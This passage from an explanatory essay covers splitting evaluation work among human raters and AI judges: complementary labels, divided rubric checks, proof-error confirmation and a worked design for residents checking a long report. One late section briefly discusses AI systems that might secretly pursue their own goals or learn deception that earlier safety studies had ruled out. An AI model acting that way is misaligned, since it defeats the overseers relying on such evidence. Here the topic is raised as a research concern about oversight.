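The opposite mistake, claiming a question from another field, becomes more common because K − 1 questions go to the wrong specialist for every question that goes to the right one. With 16 specialists and 1,600 questions, about 1,500 go to someone from the wrong field. If those specialists wrongly claim 5% of them, there will be 75 false full labels alongside the 100 correct ones.

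It also matters that the organiser chooses which answer to ask about. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, workers could choose which label to rule out. They favoured easily recognised labels such as "pizza", and for pictures of vehicles they tended to rule out animals. If specialists likewise ruled out only absurd answers that no AI would give, q would be 1 and the formula would put the AI's accuracy at 100%.

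The formula also requires exactly one right answer per question, but a patient can have both heart disease and a tumour. The medical summaries came from a dataset described in *Evaluating Unsupervised Text Classification* (Schopf, Braun and Matthes, 2022). A third of them belong to "general pathological conditions", a group with no obvious specialist. According to *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026), this group overlaps in meaning with the four specific ones. Real specialists might therefore disagree about who should claim a case, but labels made from an answer key can't show that disagreement.

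### Why one ruling-out can't certify an answer

The method estimates how often an AI is right over many questions. For a single question, a complementary label shows that the AI is wrong if the label rules out the AI's answer and the specialist is right. A label that rules out a different answer is weak evidence that the AI is right. For example, if the AI is right 80% of the time and there are four possible answers, such a label raises the chance that it is right only to about 86%.

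Someone who wants to check a particular answer could instead take it to the specialist in that field. If the AI diagnoses heart disease, the cardiologist can say whether it is right, assuming the cardiologist is as reliable as the protocol requires. Scoring one AI system this way would also take less work, because 100 such questions would be as useful as 100 full labels. But if the organiser asks about random answers, they can reuse the labels to score any number of systems. That matters in a search like ADAS's, which tries many designs on the same practice questions.

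### Long texts and untrained people

Yin and colleagues suggest turning some open-ended problems into multiple-choice questions. For example, when engineers look for the cause of a software fault, each confirms that it isn't in their part of the product. This works if the fault has a single cause. A long report may contain no errors or dozens, so ruling out one passage doesn't show where any errors are.

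An organiser could turn individual claims into questions instead. If the bus report explains why passengers left one route, the possible answers might be roadworks, higher fares, a new timetable or a factory closure. A former factory worker might know that hardly any of the staff took that bus, and so rule out the closure. But passengers may have left for several reasons, and someone has to write a list that includes the right answer. The organiser would also need many such questions, and would end up with a score for the AI system's explanations in general, not a verdict on this report.

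The list of possible answers must also be short, because ruling out one of a hundred gives almost no information. Mai, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Embracing Biased Transition Matrices for Complementary-Label Learning with Many Classes*, found that software trained on complementary labels for pictures in 100 categories was only 6% accurate. Accuracy rose to 46% when the AI models doing the labelling chose from a fixed set of four labels for each group of similar pictures. Restricting the choice also makes some wrong answers more likely to be ruled out than others, so the organiser would need a different formula to estimate accuracy.

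Even without a specialty, untrained people often know enough to rule out some answers. In *Approval Voting and Incentives in Crowdsourcing*, Shah, Zhou and Peres (2015) let Mechanical Turk workers select every answer that might be right. In their example, one person thinks an animal is a cheetah or a leopard, and another thinks it is a cheetah or a jaguar. If each had to choose one answer, they might say "leopard" and "jaguar", but their full selections both include "cheetah". In three experiments with more than 200 workers each, workers selected two or three answers in over 40% of responses. Shah and colleagues didn't test whether merging the selections made the final answers more accurate.

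They also point out that a worker could select every answer to be safe. Their payment scheme discourages this with a bonus that shrinks with each extra answer selected and disappears if the worker leaves out the right answer to a test question.

Test questions would also help correct the accuracy estimate for raters' mistakes. If 4% of the complementary labels on these questions ruled out the right answer, an organiser could correct the estimate of 71% in the four-answer example back to 80%. The organiser would need some questions with known answers, and raters would have to make mistakes on them about as often as on the rest.

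## Checks divided among AI judges

Developers often have an AI model judge another model's work against a list of requirements, and some lists have more than a hundred entries. Akinwande and colleagues tested whether the verdicts improve when several copies of the judge each check part of the list. Each copy still reads the whole work, which takes an AI model only seconds.

### Four ways to use the same judge

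Each judge in these experiments is a single call to a model, meaning one request that the model answers with no memory of any other. The researchers defined four arrangements:

- one judge rules on every requirement with an ordinary budget
- one judge rules on every requirement with the budget of a whole panel
- several judges each rule on every requirement, and software merges their verdicts
- several judges each rule on a different share of the requirements

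In the grading tests, the budget is the amount a judge may write while working out its verdicts. Suppose there are 100 requirements and ten judges who may write 1,000 tokens each. If they divide the list, each judge makes ten decisions with 100 tokens per decision. A single judge with the full 10,000 tokens also has 100 per decision, but must make all 100 decisions. If the divided judges do better, the cause must be the number of decisions per judge, because everything else is the same. In the third arrangement, the panel may also write 10,000 tokens in total, but all ten judges check every requirement.

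Akinwande and colleagues express their explanation as a formula for the chance that a judge catches an unmet requirement:

P = ρ × g(b/n) × h(n)

Here n is the number of decisions, b is the budget, and ρ is the chance that the evidence can expose the failure at all. The value of g rises with the budget per decision, and h falls once n exceeds what the judge can handle. A bigger budget increases g but not h, which only a shorter list can increase.

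The researchers tested the formula by having Anthropic's small model Haiku 4.5 look for mistakes in lists of multiplications. With 16 tokens per multiplication, its agreement with the right answers (Cohen's kappa) fell from 0.645 for lists of eight to 0.516 for lists of 32. With 128 tokens per multiplication, it fell from 0.839 to 0.615. But when the researchers gave one judge more tokens and told it to work step by step, it made no mistakes even on lists of 64. For easy arithmetic, then, these changes worked as well as dividing the list.

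### Results on a long list of requirements

The main test used PaperBench, a collection of attempts to reproduce AI research papers. Experts have graded each attempt requirement by requirement. For one attempt with 116 requirements, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 judge either all of them or a random selection. When the work was divided, each judge ruled on a single requirement. The table shows how closely the judges agreed with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa.

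| | 8 requirements | 16 | 32 | 64 | 116 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 0.631 | 0.671 | 0.569 | 0.599 | 0.604 |
| One judge, full budget | 0.708 | 0.691 | 0.636 | 0.632 | 0.598 |
| Divided judges | 0.748 | 0.731 | 0.757 | 0.746 | 0.789 |

On the full list, the judges that split the checks reached an agreement of 0.789, while the single judge reached 0.604 with an ordinary budget and 0.598 with the full one. But the single judge was already behind with eight requirements, and its agreement fell only slightly as the list grew. A longer list had a clearer effect on the weaker model Sonnet 4.6, whose agreement as a single judge fell from 0.772 with 16 requirements to 0.553 with 116.

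The budgets in this test were less equal than the design implies. The full-budget judge could write at most 8,000 tokens, or about 69 per requirement, while each divided judge could write 1,500 tokens about its one requirement. The divided judges also read the whole attempt a total of 116 times, and the budget doesn't count reading.

Results from a version with fewer calls suggest that lack of room to write was not the main problem. When Sonnet 4.6 judged requirements in groups of 32, its agreement was 0.86, compared with 0.73 when it judged them one at a time and 0.70 when it judged them all at once. The groups needed four calls and about one twenty-third as much input as judging requirements singly. At the usual limit of 1,500 tokens per call, the four judges could write 6,000 tokens in total, less than the full-budget judge was allowed.

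The figure of 0.86 may be too high. In another run, Sonnet 4.6 judged 32 requirements from the same list in one call and scored 0.729. The difference could be due to chance or to which requirements were grouped together. It is safer to conclude that giving each judge one requirement is needlessly expensive than to conclude that 32 is the right number.

Dividing the list also let a weaker model beat a stronger one. Sonnet 4.6 judges who split the list reached 0.75, compared with 0.68 for a single Opus 4.6 judge. With the full budget, the Opus judge matched them.

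When the list of requirements is short, a single judge with a checklist can replace several judges who divide the checks. The researchers had one judge fill in a table with a supporting quotation and a verdict for each requirement. With 16 requirements, Opus 4.8 did about as well using the table as judges who divided the checks. With 116 requirements, its agreement was 0.57 with the table, which was lower than without it. Judges who divided the checks reached 0.74.

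### Smaller gains, and none

The researchers repeated the comparison on other kinds of work. In the legal test, the judges graded documents against lawyers' requirements and could consult the source contract, which was typically about 34,000 tokens long. In the clinical test, they answered 22 standard questions about whether a medical trial's methods could have biased its results. The last row of the table comes from a test in which judges compared simple facts in short biographies with a Wikipedia article.

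| Task | Judge | One judge | One judge, full budget | Divided judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal work | Opus 4.8 | 0.612 | 0.628 | 0.655 |
| Legal work | Haiku 4.5 | 0.338 | 0.381 | 0.436 |
| Clinical trials | Haiku 4.5 | 0.340 | 0.340 | 0.416 |
| Clinical trials | Sonnet 4.6 | 0.470 | 0.456 | 0.458 |
| Simple facts, 30 at a time | Sonnet 4.6 | 0.620 | 0.634 | 0.638 |

The gain for Opus on legal work is small, and with only 13 legal tasks it is barely distinguishable from chance. On clinical trials, dividing the questions helped only the weakest judge, Haiku, and only when each call covered one or two questions. The stronger models could apparently handle 22 questions at once. In a separate comparison on the same trials, Opus 4.8 judges that divided the work did slightly worse than a single judge with the full budget.

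Division also did not help when the judge could check each item by reading it directly. In one test, Opus 4.8 looked for faulty code changes in bundles of up to 64 unrelated changes. The researchers scored how well it separated faulty changes from sound ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With 64 changes, a single judge scored 0.833, and four judges dividing the work scored 0.757.

Dividing the list also can't make up for a judge that doesn't understand the work. On another PaperBench attempt, with 174 requirements, dividing the list raised Sonnet 4.6's agreement with the experts from 0.046 to 0.165, which is still close to chance. When the researchers asked a single judge to record what it had checked on this attempt, it listed only 16% of the requirements, and it rejected 74% of those that the experts considered met. But on the attempt with 116 requirements, the same model recorded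 checking all of them and still rejected 29% of those that were met. A judge's record of what it checked is therefore a poor guide to whether its list is too long.

Akinwande and colleagues also tried splitting each requirement into two to four smaller checks. A final model call then combined the answers without looking at the work again, much as Ought combined its judges' verdicts. This raised Sonnet's agreement on the attempt with 116 requirements to 0.857, but lowered agreement on the legal and clinical tasks. Requirements that call for an overall judgement are apparently judged less well when the judge sees only answers about the pieces.

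Division also made the judges harder to mislead through the way a work was presented.

Two other studies fit the idea that the length of the list matters mainly when it exceeds what the judge can handle. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared judging all requirements in one call with judging each separately, on answers to medical and scientific questions. The single call was less accurate in seven of eight settings, and accuracy fell most for the smaller of the two judges. That judge became too lenient, whereas the overloaded Sonnet judge had been too harsh, so an organiser can't assume that an overloaded judge will reject too much rather than accept too much. The study used a vote of three stronger models as its answer key, so it measures agreement with those models, not with people.

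Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested three language-model judges against human verdicts on short texts with about five requirements each. The judges were 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points more accurate when they saw the whole list at once than when it was divided. When one set of learners' essays was excluded, none of the differences was distinguishable from chance. Lists of about five requirements are apparently too short for division to help.

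### Finding possible errors, then confirming them

A judge looking for mistakes in a long proof has to find a suspicious step and then decide whether it is wrong. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, gave these jobs to separate AI calls. They wanted to save mathematicians' time by filtering out invalid proofs, because AI systems can write far more proofs than experts can read. Valid proofs of hard problems are rare, so a filter that often rejected them would be useless. They therefore limited the share of valid proofs a filter could reject, usually to 5%, and measured how many invalid ones it removed.

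In the first step, an AI model lists specific possible errors in the proof. It splits the proof in two at a sensible point, can then split each half again, and examines the whole proof and each piece, up to seven texts in all. The model keeps the full proof in view throughout, because a piece read on its own can look wrong when the explanation is elsewhere. Similarly, in the captioning system, everyone heard the whole lecture but concentrated on different seconds of it.

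In the second step, a fresh call receives the proof and one proposed error, and classifies the error as imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the proof. The system repeats this 16 times for each proposed error and rejects the proof if enough of the 16 answers for any one error rate it as serious. This combines a vote on each error with the weakest-link rule across errors. The first step can tolerate many false alarms because the second removes most of them.

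Nie and colleagues expected the second job to be easier because it doesn't involve searching. They tested this with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on 94 proofs for research-level problems. On the same scale from 0.5 to 1 as before, the model scored 0.68 when it judged whole proofs and 0.90 when it judged single proposed errors. But the tasks differ, and so does the source of the labels. People labelled the whole proofs, while a stronger AI model decided which proposed errors were serious. The higher score supports separating the steps, but it doesn't mean that the system would score 0.90 on whole proofs.

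A fairer test compared the whole system with a method that judged each complete proof 16 times and rejected it if enough of the judgements were negative. The table shows the share of invalid proofs that each method rejected while rejecting no more than 5% of the valid ones.

| Proofs | Voting on whole proofs | Searching, then confirming |
|---|---|---|
| Problems from a university competition | 38.4% | 70.4% |
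| Hard problems checked step by step by experts | 69.2% | 84.7% |
| Research-level problems | 35.9% | 58.0% |

On average, this would send 46% fewer invalid proofs to the experts, or 57% fewer after the researchers trained the model that confirms errors. Extra votes on whole proofs didn't close the gap. On the competition problems, going from 16 votes to 64 left the share of invalid proofs removed at about 40%. Rejecting a proof whenever any of the 16 judges objected didn't work either, because it rejected too many valid proofs.

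The sets contained 35 to 50 valid proofs each, so the 5% limit allowed only one or two wrongful rejections. The researchers also chose the rejection thresholds using the same proofs they tested on, as Ought had done with its settings. Unlike Ought, they then set a threshold in advance using 100 other valid proofs and tested it. On the competition problems, the system removed 45 of 58 invalid proofs and 2 of 50 valid ones. Voting on whole proofs, with a threshold set the same way, removed no proofs.

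Nie and colleagues used weaker models in these tests to imitate problems that are too hard for the judge. With stronger models, their system found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints they tried it on. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the papers' main results still held after revision.

The method reduces the experts' reading but doesn't replace them. In the research-level test, 42% of the invalid proofs still got through to them.

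### How reliable AI judges are on long reports

Unlike a proof, which is either valid or not, a report can be accurate and still fail to answer the question. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared AI judges with experts on 1,966 outputs averaging 9,250 tokens, or about 7,000 words. These included research reports, scientific surveys, fiction and medical reviews. For most of them, the test was whether the AI and the experts preferred the same output from a pair.

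The researchers tried 32 combinations of model and instructions. The best matched the experts 67.4% of the time and the average was 56.4%, while guessing between two outputs would score about 50%. They tested models such as GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Stronger models are now available and may do better.

Accuracy fell as outputs got longer on three of the six sets of texts, but not on the others. Judges also gave too much credit for breadth. One user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the direction of its molecules is uncertain. The answer ran to about 12,000 tokens but spent only a few sentences on that uncertainty. An AI judge gave it 9.26 out of 10, while the human score was 5.87. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) likewise reports that judges weighed structure and surface detail instead of the points they were told to look for.

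Giving the judges written criteria raised their average accuracy from 54.8% to 70.8% on one set of research reports, but lowered it on the medical reviews. *DRBench Pro* (2026) scored reports by combining yes-or-no verdicts on a detailed list of criteria, about 300 per report in a hand-checked sample. Across 72 reports, its scores had a Kendall's tau of 0.70 to 0.75 with experts' assessments, meaning that the two ranked roughly 85% to 88% of pairs in the same order. A long list of narrow questions may therefore rank reports much better than one broad question, and this is the kind of list that Akinwande and colleagues found worth dividing.

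Adding more AI judges helps less. When Akinwande and colleagues had the same model judge each group of requirements several times and took a majority vote, agreement with the experts rose by only 0.011. Judges from different companies also share mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch found that language models from three other companies repeated 96% of one AI judge's most confident errors. If the models' mistakes had been independent, they would have repeated about half. People share mistakes too, as the captioning volunteers did, but a person may notice something that every AI judge overlooks.

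### What might carry over to people

None of these experiments divided the checks among people, who differ from AI judges most in how long they take to read. At 240 words a minute, a person needs about half an hour to read a 7,000-word report. If 116 people each checked one requirement against the whole report, they would spend 58 hours on reading alone. Four people with about 30 requirements each would spend two hours. The finding that checking requirements in larger groups can work as well as checking them one at a time therefore matters more for people than for AI, if it holds for them.

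The AI results don't show how many checks to give each person, since the right number ranged from one or two for Haiku on clinical trials to more than 22 for stronger models on the same questions. People's limits probably also have a different cause. An AI judge loses accuracy within a single answer, whereas a person tires over an hour and can recover by taking a break. People also speed up as they get to know a text, which happened with the annotators who scored summaries clause by clause, so very small shares would waste that familiarity. An organiser could choose the number by giving raters lists of different lengths, including some checks with known answers, and seeing where accuracy drops.

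Older evidence suggests that people judge better when they consider one quality at a time. Rao and Callison-Burch cite research going back to 1920 on the halo effect, in which a rater's general impression affects their scores for separate qualities. Someone who enjoys a report's clear writing may rate its evidence too highly. If different people rated the writing and the evidence, one score would not influence the other, though a good first impression could still sway each rater.

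Answering some questions requires the whole text, whether the judge is a person or an AI. In the clinical trial records, human assessors had cited a single supporting paragraph for only 13% of their answers and had drawn on the whole study for the rest. Untrained people who each had one page of such a study could not have answered most of the questions, even if each person had only a few to answer.

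Separating the search for errors from their confirmation looks better suited to untrained people, because confirming a specific error can take much less reading than searching for one. A resident who is shown the bus report's table next to its summary can easily see that they disagree. The nearest test with people gave a mixed result. In Subbiah and colleagues' study, GPT-4's suggestions helped the freelancers find more of the faulty summaries but also led them to reject sound ones. The freelancers considered all the suggestions for a summary before giving one verdict on it, whereas Nie and colleagues' system judges each suggestion separately and can dismiss it as minor, which might have prevented some of those false alarms. People would also find it harder to confirm errors in a proof than in a report written for the public, because judging even a single step of a proof may take a specialist.

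## How a group could check one long report: a worked design

None of the experiments so far had untrained people divide up one long report, check all of it and reach a joint verdict. The design below illustrates what that might take. It has not been tested, and its error rates are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

Suppose the town's bus report has grown to 21 sections of about 1,000 words each, and the organiser has found 21 residents to check it. At 240 words a minute, a section takes about four minutes to read and the whole report about an hour and a half.

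### Covering every pair of sections

If each resident reads one section, they cover the whole report in four minutes, but nobody can compare any of the 210 possible pairs of sections. For example, no one could notice if the summary in section 1 contradicted the table in section 17.

A resident with five sections can compare ten pairs, so 21 residents can compare 210. That is exactly enough to cover every pair if no two people get the same one. Random assignment would give some pairs to several people and leave about 75 unassigned.

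To avoid repeats, the organiser can write the numbers 1 to 21 around a clock face and give the first rater sections 3, 6, 7, 12 and 14. Each new rater gets the same pattern moved on by one, with 1 following 21:

| Rater | Sections |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 6, 7, 12, 14 |
| 2 | 4, 7, 8, 13, 15 |
| 3 | 5, 8, 9, 14, 16 |
| … | … |
| 11 | 1, 3, 13, 16, 17 |
| … | … |
| 21 | 2, 5, 6, 11, 13 |

This works because of the gaps between the five starting numbers. Counting clockwise from each number to each of the others gives 20 distances, and OEIS's *A095029*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of number sequences, shows that each distance from 1 to 20 appears exactly once. For any two sections, therefore, exactly one rater gets both. For example, section 1 is five steps clockwise from section 17, and the only numbers in the pattern with that gap are 7 and 12. Moving the pattern on by ten turns 7 and 12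 into 17 and 1, so rater 11 gets both the table and the summary.

Mathematicians call this arrangement a projective plane of order 4. *Projective Plane of Order 4* describes it as 21 points and 21 lines, with five points on each line and exactly one line through any two points. Here the points are sections and the lines are raters. Five raters read each section, and any two raters share exactly one section.

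Similar patterns exist for some other sizes. According to MathWorld, Singer proved in 1938 that there is one whenever the number of sections per rater is one more than a prime number or a power of a prime. Examples include 13 sections with four per rater, 31 with six, and 91 with ten. An organiser with 19 sections could use the pattern for 21 and leave two numbers blank.

Each resident now reads for about 21 minutes. Together they spend over seven hours reading the equivalent of five whole reports. Five people who each read the whole report would spend the same total time, and all five would see every pair. Sharing out the sections is therefore worthwhile only if people will read carefully for 20 minutes but not for an hour and a half.

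### Contradictions among three sections

Some contradictions involve more than two sections. Suppose the report states that the company owns 30 buses (section 4), that each route needs four buses at rush hour (section 9), and that the company should run nine routes (section 15). Any two of these statements are compatible, but nine routes would need 36 buses. Only rater 2 has both sections 4 and 15, and rater 2 doesn't have section 9, so no rater has all three.

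The 21 raters see 210 of the 1,330 possible groups of three sections, or about 16%. Covering every group of three takes much more reading. For a report with 22 sections, an arrangement called the Steiner system S(3,6,22) covers them all with 77 raters reading six sections each. Each rater sees 20 groups of three, and 77 × 20 = 1,540, the number of such groups in 22 sections.

This takes 462 section readings, the same as 21 people each reading the whole report. Each person reads for only 25 minutes, but the group spends 32 hours in total. Every pair of sections also gets five readers instead of one. Few organisers could justify this much reading, so for most reports it makes more sense to cover every pair and look for wider contradictions in some other way.

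### How many flags should reject a report

In the 21-section design, suppose a rater flags any section that seems to contain an error and any pair of sections that seem to contradict each other. A rater wrongly flags a sound section 2% of the time, and for now we assume that raters make mistakes independently.

If a single flag is enough to reject the report, a sound report passes only if none of the 105 readings produces a false alarm. The chance of that is 0.98<sup>105</sup>, or 12%, so the group rejects 88% of sound reports. Adding readers makes false alarms a bigger problem under this rule, since a group with one reader per section would reject only 35%.

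The organiser could instead require two flags on the same section. The chance that at least two of five readers wrongly flag a sound section is

1 − 0.98<sup>5</sup> − 5 × 0.02 × 0.98<sup>4</sup> = 0.38%

Across 21 sections, this adds up to about an 8% chance of rejecting a sound report.

The rule also catches most errors inside a section. If each reader notices a real error 60% of the time, the chance that at least two of five notice it is

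1 − 0.4<sup>5</sup> − 5 × 0.6 × 0.4<sup>4</sup> = 91%

But the rule never catches a contradiction between two sections, because only one rater reads both and nobody else can flag it. The organiser would have paid for five times the reading to cover every pair, then discarded everything the raters found by comparing sections.

The 8% figure also depends heavily on how often raters wrongly flag sound sections. At a rate of 5%, the two-flag rule rejects 38% of sound reports, and at 10% it rejects 83%. The crowd workers who checked hotel descriptions marked so many correct facts as errors that a 2% rate may be optimistic for untrained people.

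### Giving lone flags a second check

A better rule is to send each lone flag to three new raters. They see the first rater's reason and the flagged section, or both sections if the flag is about a contradiction. If at least two agree that the error is real, the organiser rejects the report.

The fresh raters can come from the same 21 residents. For any two sections, nine residents have read at least one, which leaves 12 who have read neither.

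Suppose a fresh rater confirms a real error 80% of the time and a false alarm 10% of the time. The 80% is higher than the 60% chance of noticing an error because AI judges did better at confirming specific errors than at judging whole proofs, and people may too. If two out of three votes are needed, the fresh raters would uphold 90% of real errors and 3% of false alarms.

| What it takes to reject the report | Sound reports rejected | Errors inside a section caught | Contradictions between two sections caught |
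|---|---|---|---|
| One flag | 88% | 99% | 60% |
| Two flags on the same section | 8% | 91% | 0% |
| Three flags on the same section | 0.2% | 68% | 0% |
| Two flags, or one that fresh raters confirm | 13% | 98% | 54% |

The second check adds little work. A sound report gets about two lone flags on average, which adds six short checks to the 105 section readings. The 13% does not include false reports of contradictions. If raters also wrongly flagged one pair in 200, the group would reject about 15% of sound reports.

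The second check can't recover a contradiction if the only rater who had both sections missed it. To catch more of these, the organiser could shuffle the section numbers and repeat the assignment with 21 more raters. Two people would then see each pair, and the chance that at least one of them notices a contradiction would rise from 60% to 84%. Together, the two rounds would take ten times as much reading as going through the report once.

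The fresh raters should also say how serious each error is, so the organiser can correct small errors and reject the report only for serious ones.

### When raters miss the same errors

These calculations assume that one rater's chance of noticing an error doesn't depend on whether the others noticed it. But the captioning volunteers tended to miss the same words, and careful readers of short stories overlooked the same twists of meaning.

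Suppose two thirds of errors are obvious and each reader catches them 85% of the time, while the rest are subtle and each reader catches them 10% of the time. Each reader still catches 60% of errors on average. But the two-flag rule catches only 69% of errors inside a section instead of 91%, because it catches nearly all the obvious ones and only 8% of the subtle ones. Using ten readers instead of five raises the total to 75%. If readers made mistakes independently, ten of them would catch more than 99%.

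False alarms can cluster too. Suppose one section of a sound report is so confusing that 30% of readers wrongly flag it, while only 0.6% wrongly flag each of the other sections. The average false-alarm rate is still 2%, but the two-flag rule rejects 48% of sound reports instead of 8%. The five readers' flags look like independent confirmation, but the same confusing passage caused them.

Fresh raters from the same town may find that section just as confusing. The organiser would do better to bring in someone with different knowledge, such as a bus driver, or to bring in an AI judge with access to the company's records. An expert could also check a few sections that nobody flagged. If the expert finds errors there, the organiser learns which kinds of error the residents tend to miss.

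### When sections depend on the same assumption

A report can also mislead a group whose members all judge their own sections correctly. Suppose three sections, on fares, advertising and parking, each argue that a new bus route would pay for itself, but all three use the same survey of how many people would ride it.

If each argument had an independent 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that all three were wrong would be 0.8%. But if the survey has a 10% chance of being badly flawed, and a flawed survey undermines all three arguments, the chance that all three are wrong is at least 10%. Comparing the sections in pairs reveals no contradiction because they use the same numbers.

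*Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes this problem in AI safety research. In its example, an AI system writes ten papers, each giving evidence that the next system isn't secretly pursuing its own goals. The risk would look low if the papers were independent, but it is much higher if all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave and that theory may be wrong. The overall conclusion can then be badly overconfident even if no individual paper contains a mistake.

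According to the paper, such uncertainty is shared because copies of an AI system have the same training, reviewers have similar biases, and studies often use the same methods or assumptions. An AI-written bus report could have all these problems. If one system wrote all 21 sections, it could repeat the same misunderstanding in every one.

Checking pairs can miss these connections because, as the paper points out, several pieces of evidence can be linked as a group even when no two of them are. Links can also change suddenly, according to the paper. If a new AI system learns a kind of deception that earlier studies had ruled out, all the studies that relied on its absence fail at once.

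One response is to judge only the few most important papers, since fewer pieces of evidence are easier to combine. But the result then depends on whoever picks those papers. The paper also suggests borrowing the diagrams that forecasters and safety engineers use to show which pieces of evidence depend on others.

A group of residents could do something simpler. Each rater could list the main sources and assumptions behind a section, and the organiser could combine the lists. The passenger survey would then appear under all three arguments, and the organiser could have someone check it. This would work only for assumptions that the raters noticed. If the whole report assumed that the town's largest employer was staying, every rater might leave that out.

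### When people disagree about a part

Even careful raters will disagree about some sections. They may all agree that a survey included 200 passengers but differ on whether that is enough to justify a new route. Ought's judges disagreed just as widely about single steps of an argument. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* notes that current proposals for dividing up hard judgements assume one person can judge each part clearly and correctly, which often won't be true.

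According to the paper, dividing the work can still help as long as each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole. A resident may be unsure whether 200 passengers is enough, but that question is easier to judge than whether the town should adopt the entire plan.

However, for the group to do better than a single reader, each section may have to be much easier to judge than the whole report. Suppose a person who reads the whole of a sound report accepts it 70% of the time. If 21 people each judge one section and are right 98% of the time, all 21 will accept their sections only 65% of the time. Under the weakest-link rule, the group then does worse than the single reader, even though each person has a much easier job.

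Existing proposals also don't explain well how to combine uncertain answers that depend on one another. In a debate that divides a claim into logical steps, the claim follows if every step is right. The bus report's raters may instead conclude that one argument for the route is 70% likely to be right and another 80%. The probability of the conclusion then depends on what the two arguments share, which a simple vote can't account for. The paper recommends testing new methods on tasks that only experts can judge and where the evidence is connected in complicated ways.

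### Giving raters a view of the whole

Raters would find it easier to judge their own sections if they knew roughly what was in the others. In *Context Trees*, Verroios and Bernstein (2014) tested a way to provide this overview without anyone reading everything. They asked Mechanical Turk workers to rate how important each part of a story or film was to the plot. The story was 4,193 words long, split into 29 parts, and the film was 104 minutes long, split into 30.

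The work began with summaries, and four workers did each task. For the story, each worker read four neighbouring parts and summarised them. Other workers read the summaries of three neighbouring groups of parts, voted for the best summary of each group, and wrote a new one covering all three. This continued until one summary covered the whole story. Workers also chose a typical scene to pass on with each summary, so that those at later stages saw some of the original. The organiser gave everyone a standard name for each character to prevent confusion.

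New workers then went back down through the levels. They read the overall summary, then the more detailed summaries leading to their part of the story. For each item at the next level down, they described the most important event and rated it from 1 to 7. At the lowest level, they rated the original scenes.

People tend to overrate whatever they have just spent time on, so the software adjusted these ratings to keep any scene from counting for more than its subplot. Suppose workers had given a subplot 0.5 out of 1, and someone rated its three scenes 3, 3 and 6. The scene rated 6 gets the subplot's full 0.5, and the scenes rated 3 get half of that, 0.25 each.

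The story shows why going back down matters. Two police officers disagree about whether a man they left in a burning building was already dead. In an early scene, one of them puts out the flames on another man by covering him with snow. This seems like a passing detail until the end, when it explains the disagreement. The snow had chilled the officer's hands, so the dead man's skin felt warm to him. OpenAI's method for summarising books could have permanently dropped this scene at the first step. With Context Trees, people rated the original scene after learning how the story ended, and their ratings placed it among the five most important.

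Verroios and Bernstein compared the results with the choices of four experienced freelancers who had read the whole story or watched the whole film. When choosing at most eight film scenes, Context Trees matched three to four times as many of the freelancers' choices as workers who saw only four neighbouring scenes did. For the story, it matched about 50% more when choosing at most 11 parts.

The researchers tested the differences statistically for the top six parts. On the film, Context Trees did about as well as Mechanical Turk workers who had watched all of it. On the story, workers who had read all of it did significantly better than Context Trees. These tests probably overstate how certain the results are, because they repeatedly resampled the same ten ratings for each part and because the study used only one story and one film.

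The researchers also tried giving workers only the overall summary before they rated each part. This worked about as well as the full method for the story but much worse for the film, because the film's summary left out too much of the plot. Raters of a short report might therefore need only a one-page overview, while raters of a long one would also need summaries of the chapters around their own sections.

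Context Trees cost $210 for the film and $70 for the story, more than the $80 and $40 it cost to have four Mechanical Turk workers watch or read the whole thing. By the researchers' formula, the method takes about 2 + 3/(b − 1) times as much work as having people rate the parts separately, where b is the number of items each person combines, so it takes three times the work when b is four. Combining more items at once takes less work overall but gives each person more to read, and workers may then write worse summaries.

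The method also helped people correct one another's mistakes. In another test, Mechanical Turk workers looked for patterns in a grid of 462,400 words. The patterns formed numbers and letters, and patterns of those formed a picture of a tennis player. As they worked up from the words to the picture, workers missed so many patterns that much of the player's body and racket was missing. Once workers at lower levels could see the rough picture, they filled in most of the gaps.

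None of this tested whether people could find errors. An overview would help a rater notice that a section conflicts with the report's main conclusion, but not that it conflicts with a small figure the overview leaves out, so raters would still need to compare the original sections. The overview could also mislead them if the same AI system wrote both it and the report, because both might contain the same mistake.

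*The Knowledge Accelerator* (2016) presents a system in which software maintains the overall view of the answer. Mechanical Turk workers researched questions such as how to unclog a bathroom drain, each working on only a small part of the answer. According to Spice (2016), in *Big Thinking in Small Pieces*, a program sorted their findings into topics, used those topics to determine which tasks people should do next, and built up the structure of the final article. Earlier systems usually had a person outline the article in advance, often without knowing much about the subject.

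The researchers tested the system on 11 questions. Paid reviewers rated its articles significantly higher than comparison web pages, including the top five Google results, though travel sites were an exception. Each article cost about $100. The results suggest that people who each see a small part can produce a coherent article if software tracks how the parts fit together, although a good rating doesn't show that an article is free of contradictions.

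An organiser could use the same idea to find contradictions without assigning every pair of sections to a rater. Each rater would note the main facts in a section, and software would sort the notes by topic. All the notes about the bus fleet would then go to one person, who would see 30 buses, four buses per route and nine routes. This would catch a contradiction among three sections with far less reading than the 77-rater design. But it would fail if the person reading section 9 didn't think the number of buses per route was worth noting.
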